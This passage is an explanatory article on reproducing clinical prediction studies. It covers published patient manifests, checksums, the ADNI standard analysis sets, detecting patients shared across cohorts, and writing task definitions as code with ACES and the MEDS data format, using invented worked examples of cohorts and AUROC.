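| Database version | MIMIC-IV 3.1 | which release to look in |
| Patient identifier | patient 417 | which samples belong to one person |
| Sample identifier | stay 2093 | which stay, scan or hour the model scored |
| Index time | hour 24 of the stay | which data the model could use |
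| Label | died in hospital | the answer the team scored against |
| Reason for exclusion | stay under 24 hours | why someone in the database is not in the study |
| Fold | test | which part of the split the sample was in |
| Checksum | one code for the whole file | whether the file has changed since publication |

Listing a reason for exclusion only makes sense if the file also has rows for the patients the team left out. Readers can use these rows to recount how many patients each rule excluded.

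A checksum is a short code that a program calculates from the entire file. Changing a single label changes the code, so if a team prints the code in its paper, readers can confirm years later that they have the same list. The code can't show which row changed or whether the labels were right. *JudgeArena* (2026), a tool for evaluating language models, stores checksums for its prompts and its list of test items. It also records the number of items, because a mismatch with the results file means that a run stopped early or that someone filtered the file.

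A manifest doesn't contain the model's inputs, so the second team still has to extract the heart rates and blood tests itself, and can do this differently from the first team.

Teams can often share patient identifiers when they can't share records. The curators of a research database usually replace hospital numbers with arbitrary codes, which are meaningless without access to the database, and anyone with access can already see the records. Labels need more care, because "patient 417 died in hospital" is health information even if nobody can tell who patient 417 is. A team can put the list behind the same access controls as the data.

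Bottomly, Suciu and colleagues (2026) created the *Biomedical Data Manifest*, a form that describes how a dataset was collected, where it came from and how good it is, and shows each kind of reader the relevant parts. They based it on four existing templates for describing datasets and a survey of clinicians, bench scientists, data managers and computational researchers about which fields matter to them. The form could warn a team about a problem in a database, but despite its name, it would not tell the team which patients an earlier study had used.

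### Comparing two lists

In the invented database of 1,000 stays, Team A keeps the 800 stays of at least 24 hours and predicts death in hospital. Team B keeps all 1,000 and predicts death within 30 days. If both publish manifests, anyone can match the two files by stay.

The lists share 800 stays out of the 1,000 that appear in either, an overlap of 0.8. On those 800, Team A marks 60 deaths and Team B marks 84. The labels differ on 24 stays, or 3%, all of which Team A marks as survivals and Team B as deaths. Looking up those 24 patients would show that they all died after discharge, so the teams differ in whether they count those deaths.

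The comparison also separates the effect of the labels from that of the sample. The table starts with Team A's dataset, switches to Team B's labels on the same stays, then adds the other 200 stays. The AUROC is for the invented model described earlier, which ranks early deaths above 95% of survivors, later deaths in hospital above 80%, and deaths after discharge above 60%.

| Dataset | Deaths / stays | Prevalence | AUROC |
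|---|---|---|---|
| Team A's list | 60 / 800 | 7.5% | 0.800 |
| Shared stays with Team B's labels | 84 / 800 | 10.5% | 0.743 |
| Team B's list | 130 / 1,000 | 13% | 0.800 |

Team B has 70 more deaths than Team A, 24 from the different labels and 46 from the added short stays. The AUROC in the middle row is (60 × 0.80 + 24 × 0.60) ÷ 84 = 0.743, so changing the labels lowers the score by 0.057. Adding the short stays raises it by the same amount. The two teams would therefore publish identical scores, and readers would need the lists to see that two differences had cancelled out.

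The size of each part can depend on the order of the steps. Adding the short stays first raises the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.86, and changing the labels then lowers it by 0.06 instead of 0.057. Other teams can use that order only if Team A's file also includes labels for the 200 stays the team excluded.

If two papers report only totals, readers can't tell how many patients or labels they have in common. Two cohorts of 800 from the same 1,000 stays could share anywhere from 600 to 800 of them. Even if the stays were identical, 60 deaths in one paper and 84 in the other could mean anywhere from 24 to 144 conflicting labels, depending on how many patients were labeled as deaths in both. When Johnson and colleagues rebuilt a sepsis cohort that was about the right size but had almost twice the published death rate, they could not tell whether they had the wrong patients or the wrong labels.

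### The Alzheimer's analysis sets

Brain imaging researchers tried shared lists more than a decade ago. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) scans volunteers repeatedly over several years and shares the scans with other researchers. Wyman, Harvey and colleagues (2013) noted in *Standardization of Analysis Sets for Reporting Results from ADNI MRI Data* that every published study of ways to measure brain volume on these scans had used a different subset, so the methods could not be compared directly.

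Part of the cause was that developers drop scans on which their method fails, which can make a poor method look good. Suppose one method needs 100 patients to detect a drug's effect but fails on half of all scans, and another needs 150 patients and never fails. A trial using the first would have to enrol 200 people. Wyman and colleagues asked researchers to report such failures and increase their sample size estimates accordingly.

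They also defined five standard sets of scans from the project's first phase, all taken at a field strength of 1.5 tesla. To be in a set, a person needed a usable scan from every visit the set covered, all from the same scanner. The same-scanner rule removed 42 people from the sets with several visits.

| Scans required | Healthy | Mild cognitive impairment | Alzheimer's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
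| Screening | 229 | 401 | 188 | 818 |
| All through year 1 | 195 | 311 | 133 | 639 |
| Screening, year 1 and year 2 | 169 | 234 | 101 | 504 |
| All through year 2 | 168 | 212 | 99 | 479 |
| All through year 3 | 135 | 148 | 99 | 382 |

For each set, the project published the subject identifiers, scan dates and image identifiers. It also divided the 818 people into 40% for training and 60% for testing, and separately into ten folds for cross-validation. Both divisions balanced the groups by diagnosis, age and type of scan. These files held most of what a manifest needs.

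Authors still have to name the set they used, because people with mild cognitive impairment make up 49% of the screening set and 39% of the three-year set. For the later phases, which were still collecting scans, Wyman and colleagues planned a new version each year and asked authors to state which one they had used. They asked teams that needed a different subset to publish their own list, but accepted that they could not enforce these requests.

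Later studies used the sets, but not always in full. *Joint transformer architecture in brain 3D MRI classification* (2024) took two of them and made its own random split, with 60% for training and 20% each for validation and testing. One was the three-year set for 3-tesla scanners, which by the 2013 counts has only 60 people, 18 of them with Alzheimer's. If the researchers divided it by person, the test set had about 12 people, three or four of them with the disease. If they divided it by scan, the same person's scans could be in both the training and test data, because everyone in that set had four to six scans.

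*Uncovering convolutional neural network decisions for diagnosing multiple sclerosis on conventional MRI* (2019) used 921 scans of 389 people from two standard collections to prepare a model for diagnosing multiple sclerosis. It reports 231 people with Alzheimer's and 158 healthy people, but the largest standard set has only 188 people with Alzheimer's. Swapping the two numbers doesn't quite fix this, because that set has 229 healthy people, not 231. The researchers may have counted people whose diagnosis changed to Alzheimer's during the study, whereas the standard sets keep everyone under their diagnosis at screening. A published list of the 921 scans and their labels would let readers check this, which they can't do from the names of the collections alone.

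### Finding patients who appear in two datasets

A list can also help outsiders find mistakes in a split. Wang, Purucker and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning predicts clinical endpoints from bulk transcriptomes across diseases and platforms*, built a model that predicts diagnoses, survival and other outcomes from the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue or blood sample. They gathered 1,160 public cohorts with 194,265 people, set aside 174 for testing and used 983 for development. Different research groups sometimes publish data on the same patients, so the team tried to keep cohorts that shared people on the same side of the split.

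An independent reanalysis of an earlier version found patients on both sides. Wang and colleagues then rebuilt their map of linked cohorts from several kinds of evidence:

- notes and exclusion records from when they prepared each cohort, including samples they had dropped because another cohort already had them
- survival times that coincided between two cohorts
- pairs of samples with unusually similar gene activity

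To limit false matches, they tested the gene activity rule on 180,989 pairs of cohorts from different groups of diseases, which they assumed could not share patients. They set the rule so that at most one such pair in 40,000 matched.

The new map linked 204 pairs of cohorts, compared with 143 in the original. It connected 34 of the 174 test cohorts to a development cohort, 27 of them on strong evidence. One test cohort of bowel cancer patients was almost entirely contained in a development cohort, with 133 coinciding survival times and 169 people matched by gene activity. Sixteen of the missed overlaps were already in the team's exclusion records, but nobody had used those records when making the split. This is a good argument for recording the reason for each exclusion in a manifest and checking it before splitting the data.

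The model kept its lead over its strongest rival after the team removed the test tasks affected by shared patients. Its average rank correlation (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was higher than the rival's by 0.013 on all 175 tasks and by 0.015 on the remaining 137. This doesn't show how much the shared patients had inflated the scores, because both models' scores could have fallen while the gap between them stayed about the same.

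The same person can have different codes in two cohorts, so this check needed the labels, preparation records and gene data as well as identifiers. Wang and colleagues have released the labels, records and gene data, along with files that list the linked cohorts and excluded tasks and give the evidence for each, so others can dispute a link or look for more links.

Comparing the cohorts also exposed a labeling error in one development cohort, where the team had read months as years and treated "no relapse recorded" as a relapse. The error showed up in 127 people whose follow-up times matched those in a second cohort. The two cohorts agreed on whether 124 of them had relapsed after the correction, compared with only three before it. No test task used the mislabeled cohort, and the team has published corrected labels.

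### Recording each run

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models notice when an AI-written clinical note leaves out something the patient said. They built 500 pairs of notes that differ by one known error and published each pair with the changed fact and a grade for its importance. They split the data by consultation, because pairs from the same consultation share a transcript, and fixed the 47 test consultations before their main search for better prompts.

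For each run, the team also saved a manifest recording the model, its settings, checksums of the prompts and dataset, and any code changes not yet committed to version control. They wrote a script to check these manifests. Of the 569 manifests, 539 were for complete runs, and the team released the 240 that describe the published benchmark runs.

These files let others rerun the experiment but not reproduce its exact output. When the team repeatedly sent one prompt to the main model, the wording of the answer changed even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, although the verdict was the same in all four probes. Fox and colleagues therefore released the models' raw answers and advise others to compare verdicts and error rates, not text.

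The project's companion study, *One note in three* (2026), released its labels but not its records. It examined notes from three commercial AI scribes, products that listen to a consultation and write the note. The researchers published all 618 errors they had verified, with the supporting quotations from the transcripts, but withheld the notes because the products' terms differ on republication. The consultations were simulated, so no patient's privacy was at stake. Outsiders can read the evidence for each error and run the same procedure on a product they have access to, but they can't recalculate the error rate of any of the three products.

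### What a list leaves unsolved

A manifest preserves a team's mistakes and arbitrary choices along with its good decisions. If ten teams use a list with the relapse labels reversed, their results may agree closely and all be wrong. ADNI's diagnoses were correct at screening, but a team using them to recognise Alzheimer's in year 2 scans would have an outdated label for anyone who had developed the disease since. Wyman and colleagues point readers to the later diagnoses, which teams have to add themselves. Still, an error in a published list is easier to find than one in an unpublished query.

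A shared list can also become outdated. When curators correct a database, some identifiers may disappear and some labels may become wrong. A second team would notice a missing identifier, whereas an old query can run on a new release and return different patients without warning. Wang, Purucker and colleagues trained their model on 581,503 gene profiles, but the edition they deposited has 536,287 after further quality checks. They included a column giving each profile's position in the original, so that others can match the two versions. After a list is corrected, new results can't be compared directly with older ones unless the team keeps both versions available and scores its model on each.

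When teams reuse one test set, their scores also gradually become too optimistic, because each team that adjusts its model after seeing its scores learns a little about those particular patients. Fox and colleagues acknowledge a mild form of this problem within a single study, where they ran several analyses on the same 151 test pairs without correcting for the number of comparisons.

Privacy limits who can use a list. The ADNI sets began as a proposal for publicly available lists, but ADNI now provides them only to authorised users who log in. This restriction matters little, because only those users can download the scans. For a hospital's private records, a public list would be nearly useless to outsiders, and details such as a rare reason for exclusion could help someone identify a patient. The hospital could still keep a manifest for an auditor with permission to see the data. The manifest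 would also help the original team check its own work. Fracarolli and Riezler, for example, could not recover their own published count.

Sharing the exact list lets other teams reproduce a result on the same data. Replicating the result at another hospital requires the rules that produced the list, because the identifiers don't match any patients there. If the team has written those rules as code, the code can also regenerate the list after the database changes.

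None of these projects compared teams that had a manifest with teams that had only a written description, so they don't show how much a manifest improves agreement between results. The closest evidence is the social science experiment with 85 teams, but it tested sharing code rather than lists. Most of the glucose reruns had higher errors than the published results even on the same participants, which suggests that a fixed list isn't enough.

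A simple experiment could measure how much sharing the manifest reduces the spread in results. Organisers would give every team the same published study and database, and give the manifest to a randomly chosen half of the teams. Each team would then build its dataset and run the same fixed model on it. The spread in AUROC among teams with the manifest would come mostly from how they prepared the inputs, and any extra spread among the other teams would come from not having the manifest.

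## Sharing task definitions as code

Another hospital can apply the rule a team used to select patients, but it can't use the resulting list. People can interpret a written rule differently, as the nine OHDSI teams did, and a database query usually runs on only one database. With the open-source tool ACES, a team writes the rule as a file and keeps the database-specific part separate.

Xu, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) introduced the tool in *ACES*. Two of its four creators had already documented the problem. Alistair Johnson led the attempt to rebuild cohorts from 28 MIMIC papers, and Matthew McDermott led the review of 511 conference papers.

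### The parts of a task file

An ACES file has five parts:

1. Events are things that happen to a patient, such as an admission or a death. For each one, the file gives the codes that a particular database uses to record it.
2. The trigger is the event that starts a sample. ACES checks every occurrence of it in every patient's record.
3. Time windows are stretches of the record. A window can start or end at a fixed time from the trigger, at the edge of another window, or at the next occurrence of an event.
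4. Conditions set the fewest and most times an event may occur in a window. ACES drops any sample that breaks one.
5. The label is an event in one of the windows. The sample is positive if the event occurs there.

The team also marks the start or end of one window as the index time. Only the event codes have to change from one hospital to the next.

In plain pseudo-code, Team A's task from the invented database (death in hospital, predicted from the first 24 hours) looks like this:

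```
EVENTS (each hospital fills in its own codes)
    admission    = "ADMISSION"
    discharge    = "DISCHARGE"
    death        = "DEATH"
    end of stay  = discharge or death

TRIGGER
    every admission

WINDOW 1: input
    from the start of the patient's record
    to 24 hours after the trigger (the index time)

WINDOW 2: minimum stay
    from just after the trigger
    to 24 hours after the trigger, including that moment
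    condition: no admission, discharge or death

WINDOW 3: outcome
    from just after the end of window 2
    to the next end of stay, including that moment
    label: "died" if the window contains a death, otherwise "survived"
```

ACES finds every admission, applies the time windows, drops samples that fail a condition, and returns a table with the patient, index time and label of each remaining sample. This table has most of the contents of a manifest, so a team can publish the table for people with the same database and the task definition file for everyone else.

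Small details in a task definition can change which patients are included. For example, if window 2 included the moment of the trigger, ACES would count each admission as its own readmission and drop every patient.

The documentation for ACES has three made-up patients and a stricter version of this task, which requires a stay of 48 hours and no COVID-19 diagnosis. The two files would treat the patients as follows:

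| Admission | What happened | 24-hour file | Stricter file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | discharged after 71 hours, died two years later | survived | survived |
| Patient 2 | COVID-19 diagnosis at hour 28, died at hour 51 | died | dropped |
| Patient 3, first stay | discharged after exactly 24 hours | dropped | dropped |
| Patient 3, second stay | died after five days | died | died |

Team A described its cohort as stays of 24 hours or longer, which would include Patient 3's first stay. The file drops that stay because window 2 includes the 24-hour mark. To match its description, Team A would have to move that mark into window 3.

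### Ambiguities that the file removes

The file settles the questions that many of the MIMIC papers left open, and several others.

| Question | Answer under the 24-hour file |
|---|---|
| Does a patient's second admission count? | Yes, every admission is a possible sample |
| Does the cohort include children? | Yes, because there is no condition on age |
| Does a death after discharge count? | No, because window 3 closes at discharge |
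| What happens to patients still in hospital when the data end? | ACES drops them, because window 3 has no end |
| Can the model use earlier admissions? | Yes, because window 1 starts at the beginning of the record |

If a paper doesn't mention an age limit, readers can't tell whether the team excluded children, because the team may have forgotten to report the limit. The code that built the dataset would show any age limit, unless the team filtered the data separately before or after running it.

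In the ACES paper and documentation, task descriptions sometimes differ from the files that define the tasks. One of Xu and colleagues' examples requires at least five records in the input window, but the caption describes this as more than five. The documentation describes its task as using the first 24 hours of each hospitalisation, but the input window in the file starts at the beginning of the patient's record, so a model could also use earlier admissions.

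### From a clinical question to a file

Writing a file forces a team to make choices that it could leave vague in a paper. A 2025 tutorial, MEDS's *Extracting a Prediction Task*, starts from the goal of identifying patients who will have a long stay in intensive care. It then works through an imaginary conversation between a developer and a clinician, who settle these points:

- The model makes its prediction 24 hours after admission to intensive care.
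- The cohort leaves out patients with orders for comfort care only or against resuscitation, because their doctors already know what care to expect.
- It leaves out patients discharged in the first 30 hours, because staff may know by hour 24 that they are about to go.
- A long stay is more than three days.
- The cohort leaves out patients who die, because the clinician wants to predict long stays among survivors.

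ACES can label a sample by whether an event occurs but not by how long a window lasts. The tutorial's file therefore predicts discharge from intensive care within three days instead of a stay longer than three days. This changes the cohort, although the tutorial says it changes only which label is positive. The plan excluded anyone who died before leaving intensive care, but the file excludes only people who die within three days of admission. A patient who dies in intensive care on day five is outside the planned cohort but counts as a long stay in the file.

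This is harmless in a tutorial on demonstration data. In a study, a reader could find such deaths in the file, but would wrongly assume from the written plan alone that the cohort had none.

ACES also logs how many samples each condition removes. In the tutorial's training data, the conditions removed 35 of 116 intensive care admissions for early discharge, four for do-not-resuscitate orders and three for deaths, leaving 74. A team could turn this log directly into the flow chart that reporting guidelines recommend.

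Some definitions can't be written entirely in an ACES file. ACES conditions count events but can't calculate an average or a rise in a score, and the language doesn't allow nested "and" and "or" conditions. A Sepsis-3 label depends on a two-point rise in SOFA, so a team would have to work out the onset in a separate script and add it to the data as an event. The onset would appear in the file only as "sepsis", and the choice between the three onset rules that Cohen and colleagues compared would be in the script, so the team would have to publish both. Xu and colleagues plan to extend the language to cover more complex criteria, including matched controls and information from clinical notes.

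### One format for many hospitals

ACES can read any dataset that someone has arranged as a series of events, but it works most directly with the Medical Event Data Standard, or MEDS. The specification, MEDS's *Medical Event Data Standard*, requires three columns: who the patient is, when something happened, and a code for what it was. Two optional columns hold numbers and text. An invented patient's record might look like this:

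| Patient | Time | Code | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 417 | 3 March, 08:10 | ADMISSION | |
| 417 | 3 March, 09:25 | HEART_RATE | 112 |
| 417 | 5 March, 14:40 | MEDS_DEATH | |

Each hospital converts its records into this format once. The same software can then extract a task, train a model and score it at every hospital, and the records never have to leave. McDermott now leads the project, and his 2026 slides for OHDSI, *MEDS & OHDSI*, list converters for nine sources, including MIMIC-IV, eICU and the Bern database.

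OHDSI's common format, the OMOP common data model, is much more detailed than MEDS, with 400 fields in 40 tables according to MIT Jameel Clinic's *Health AI Has a Standards Problem. Researchers Want to Fix It*. The main difference is that a hospital adopting OMOP translates its local codes into a shared vocabulary, so one code for asthma works everywhere. In MEDS, a hospital can use any codes it likes, and only birth and death have standard ones. MEDS is therefore quicker to adopt, but a list of codes from one hospital may not match any at another. A converter can turn OMOP data into MEDS and keep the shared codes.

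OMOP has had task definitions as code for years. In ATLAS, a researcher defines a cohort by an entry event, inclusion criteria and an exit, as OHDSI's *Defining Cohorts* explains, and the software turns this into a query. But the nine OHDSI teams all used ATLAS and still disagreed. Code removes the ambiguity only when it comes from the original team, because a second team writing the file from a published description still has to guess.

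The simplicity of MEDS has some drawbacks. When eICU data is in MEDS format, a "patient" can be a single hospital admission, so splitting by patient could put the same person in both the training and test sets. MEDS also requires only one time per event, so a dataset may lack the availability times that Yang and colleagues relied on.

### Matching local codes to named events

A file can define "death" as an event, but someone at each hospital still has to decide which entries in the records count as a death. In the tutorial's demonstration data from MIMIC-IV, an order against resuscitation can appear under two codes and four pieces of text, two of which begin identically except for an extra space. A developer who missed one would leave some patients with such an order in the cohort and get no error message.

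The order of entries can also matter. Suppose a second hospital has the same 800 patients as Team A, 60 of whom die. For 20 of these deaths, its staff enter the discharge a few minutes before the time of death. Window 3 closes at the first discharge or death, so ACES labels these 20 patients as survivors, and the death rate falls from 7.5% to 5%. The AUROC hardly changes, though. If the model ranks the remaining 40 deaths above 80% of the 740 true survivors and, on average, above half of the 20 mislabelled patients, the AUROC falls only from 0.80 to (0.80 × 740 + 0.50 × 20) ÷ 760 = 0.79, so the hospital would not notice the mistake from this score. It could avoid the mistake by leaving out discharges whose recorded destination is "died", but it would have to add that rule itself because the shared file doesn't contain it.

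Automatic matching helps but makes errors. Yang and colleagues' software matched 129 of 139 drug names to a standard vocabulary, and 93.8% of those matches agreed with a human reviewer's choice, so it was right for about 121 of the 139 (87%). Missing or mismatching a drug could matter a great deal if that drug defined the label.

Another approach is to match the codes once and publish the mapping. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) converted the codes from several health systems into common vocabularies and used the result as a fixed dictionary for both training and testing. Other teams could at least see how the paper treated each code. MEDS's benchmark similarly encourages hospitals to publish their event definitions even if they can't release any data.

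### The MEDS-DEV benchmark

That benchmark, MEDS-DEV, is an attempt to compare models across hospitals that can't share records. Its tasks are ACES files. Researchers add tasks or recipes for training models, and people with access to a dataset run the recipes on it and send back the scores. According to the MEDS documentation, the benchmark covers only yes-or-no outcomes, and its main metric is the AUROC.

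MEDS-DEV compares training methods, not trained models. Each hospital trains from scratch on its own patients, so the results show which methods tend to work well, but not whether a model trained in Boston would work in Bern. Patients differ, so scores from different hospitals can't be ranked against each other. The useful comparison is between models at the same hospital, repeated at many hospitals.

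In March 2026, the project's results page, MEDS's *benchmark*, still described the scores as "not yet finalized". McDermott's May 2026 slides list what the project needs, including many varied datasets and researchers willing to train models on their own data, and describe what it could achieve "if successful".

The MEDS data format is further along. McDermott and colleagues described it in *NEJM AI* in May 2026. Columbia DBMI's *Columbia-Led Team Develops Open-Source Framework to Accelerate Health AI Research*, an account from McDermott's department, reports that 21 institutions in 12 countries have adopted it. The paper *MEDS* (McDermott, Xu and colleagues, August 2025) counted more than 15 in eight countries. The Columbia account also lists 27 papers and preprints, 17 datasets or dataset formats, and 12 algorithms for training models.

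Tools built for MEDS ran between 1.9 and nearly 40,000 times faster than earlier ones, and projects that used it needed 33% to 70% fewer lines of code. These measured benefits are good reasons to adopt MEDS, and they may make researchers more willing to rerun each other's work, but speed and code length don't measure reproducibility. Measuring it would require giving several teams the same task file and checking whether their cohorts and scores agree.

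### Turning published studies into runnable tasks

*PhenoBench* provides some evidence of how well published findings hold up when converted into code. Sapir, Diament and colleagues (2026) built it from the Human Phenotype Project, a study in which more than 13,000 people have completed a first visit, with measurements including blood tests, scans and wearable sensor data. It has 90 tasks, and its definitions cover more than an ACES file does. Each task fixes the target, eligibility and timing, and a separate "track" fixes the model's inputs, the data split and the metric.

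In June 2026, the team went through 61 studies, looking for questions to turn into tasks:

| Outcome | Studies |
|---|---|
| Could run with the parts PhenoBench already had | 13 |
| Needed a missing file, such as a set of calculated features | 11 |
| Needed a function that PhenoBench lacked | 15 |
| Needed a person to choose the target or interpret the claim | 6 |
| Rejected or postponed | 16 |

The team then ran the 13 studies on real data and compared the results with the published ones. One closely matched the original comparison, ten were useful analogues that did not match it, and two were weak. Sapir and colleagues had counted a study as done once its configuration ran, but they dropped that rule after seeing these results. A new entry now needs a result on real data, a relevant baseline, a statement of what the result can't support, and one of four grades: faithful to the paper, analogue,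 weak or non-comparable.

The team wanted reusable tasks and often adapted a study's question to fit an existing one, so one close match in 13 does not mean that the other 12 studies were wrong. But the team also had unusual advantages, since it had the project's data and some of its members had co-written the original studies. Outsiders who write task files from published papers will probably produce mostly analogues too. The grade is worth copying because without it a reader could easily mistake an analogue for a reproduction.

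PhenoBench also shows that one task definition can have several cohorts, because the people included depend on the measurements each comparison requires. The team predicted fasting glucose from a wearable sensor and used R², the share of the variation between people that a model explains, to measure how much the sensor improved on age, sex and body mass index alone. The gain was 0.195 for 369 people, 0.145 for the 277 who also had three other kinds of measurement, and 0.201 for 1,029 people in a third comparison. These differences could be chance, since the 95% interval for the first figure runs from 0.090 to 0.285.

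### Comparable scores from a flawed definition

Teams that run the same file get comparable scores even if the file defines the task badly. The stricter task in the ACES documentation makes a prediction at hour 24 but keeps only patients who stay for 48 hours, so its cohort depends on information from the future. ACES still runs the file because it cannot check whether a rule makes clinical sense. YAIB has a milder version of this problem because it predicts at hour 24 but includes only stays of at least 30 hours.

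A task file can also run and produce samples that the people who wrote it probably didn't intend. Xu and colleagues tested their example tasks on about a seventh of MIMIC-IV. The task of predicting death within 30 days of discharge produced 68,547 samples from 28,416 patients, or 2.4 each. The task of predicting readmission over the same period produced 464,821 samples from 18,908 patients, or nearly 25 each. Both tasks are supposed to start from a discharge, so the readmission file was probably counting something else as well. Ten teams training models with that file would still get comparable AUROCs.

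An ACES file does not specify every step between the records and the score. Two teams using the same file can still fill in missing values differently, or apply filters like those that Subedar and colleagues tested. MEDS-DEV removes some of this variation by also fixing the training recipe and the metric, but whoever writes the recipe still chooses how to prepare the inputs, so a difference in score between two recipes may come from the preparation and not the model.

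The main advantage of a flawed definition in code over a flawed written one is that other people can easily test whether the flaw matters. Anyone who doubts the 48-hour minimum can change that number, rerun the same model and see how much the score changes. With only a written description, they would have to guess the rest of the definition, and they couldn't tell whether a change in the score came from the new minimum or from a wrong guess.
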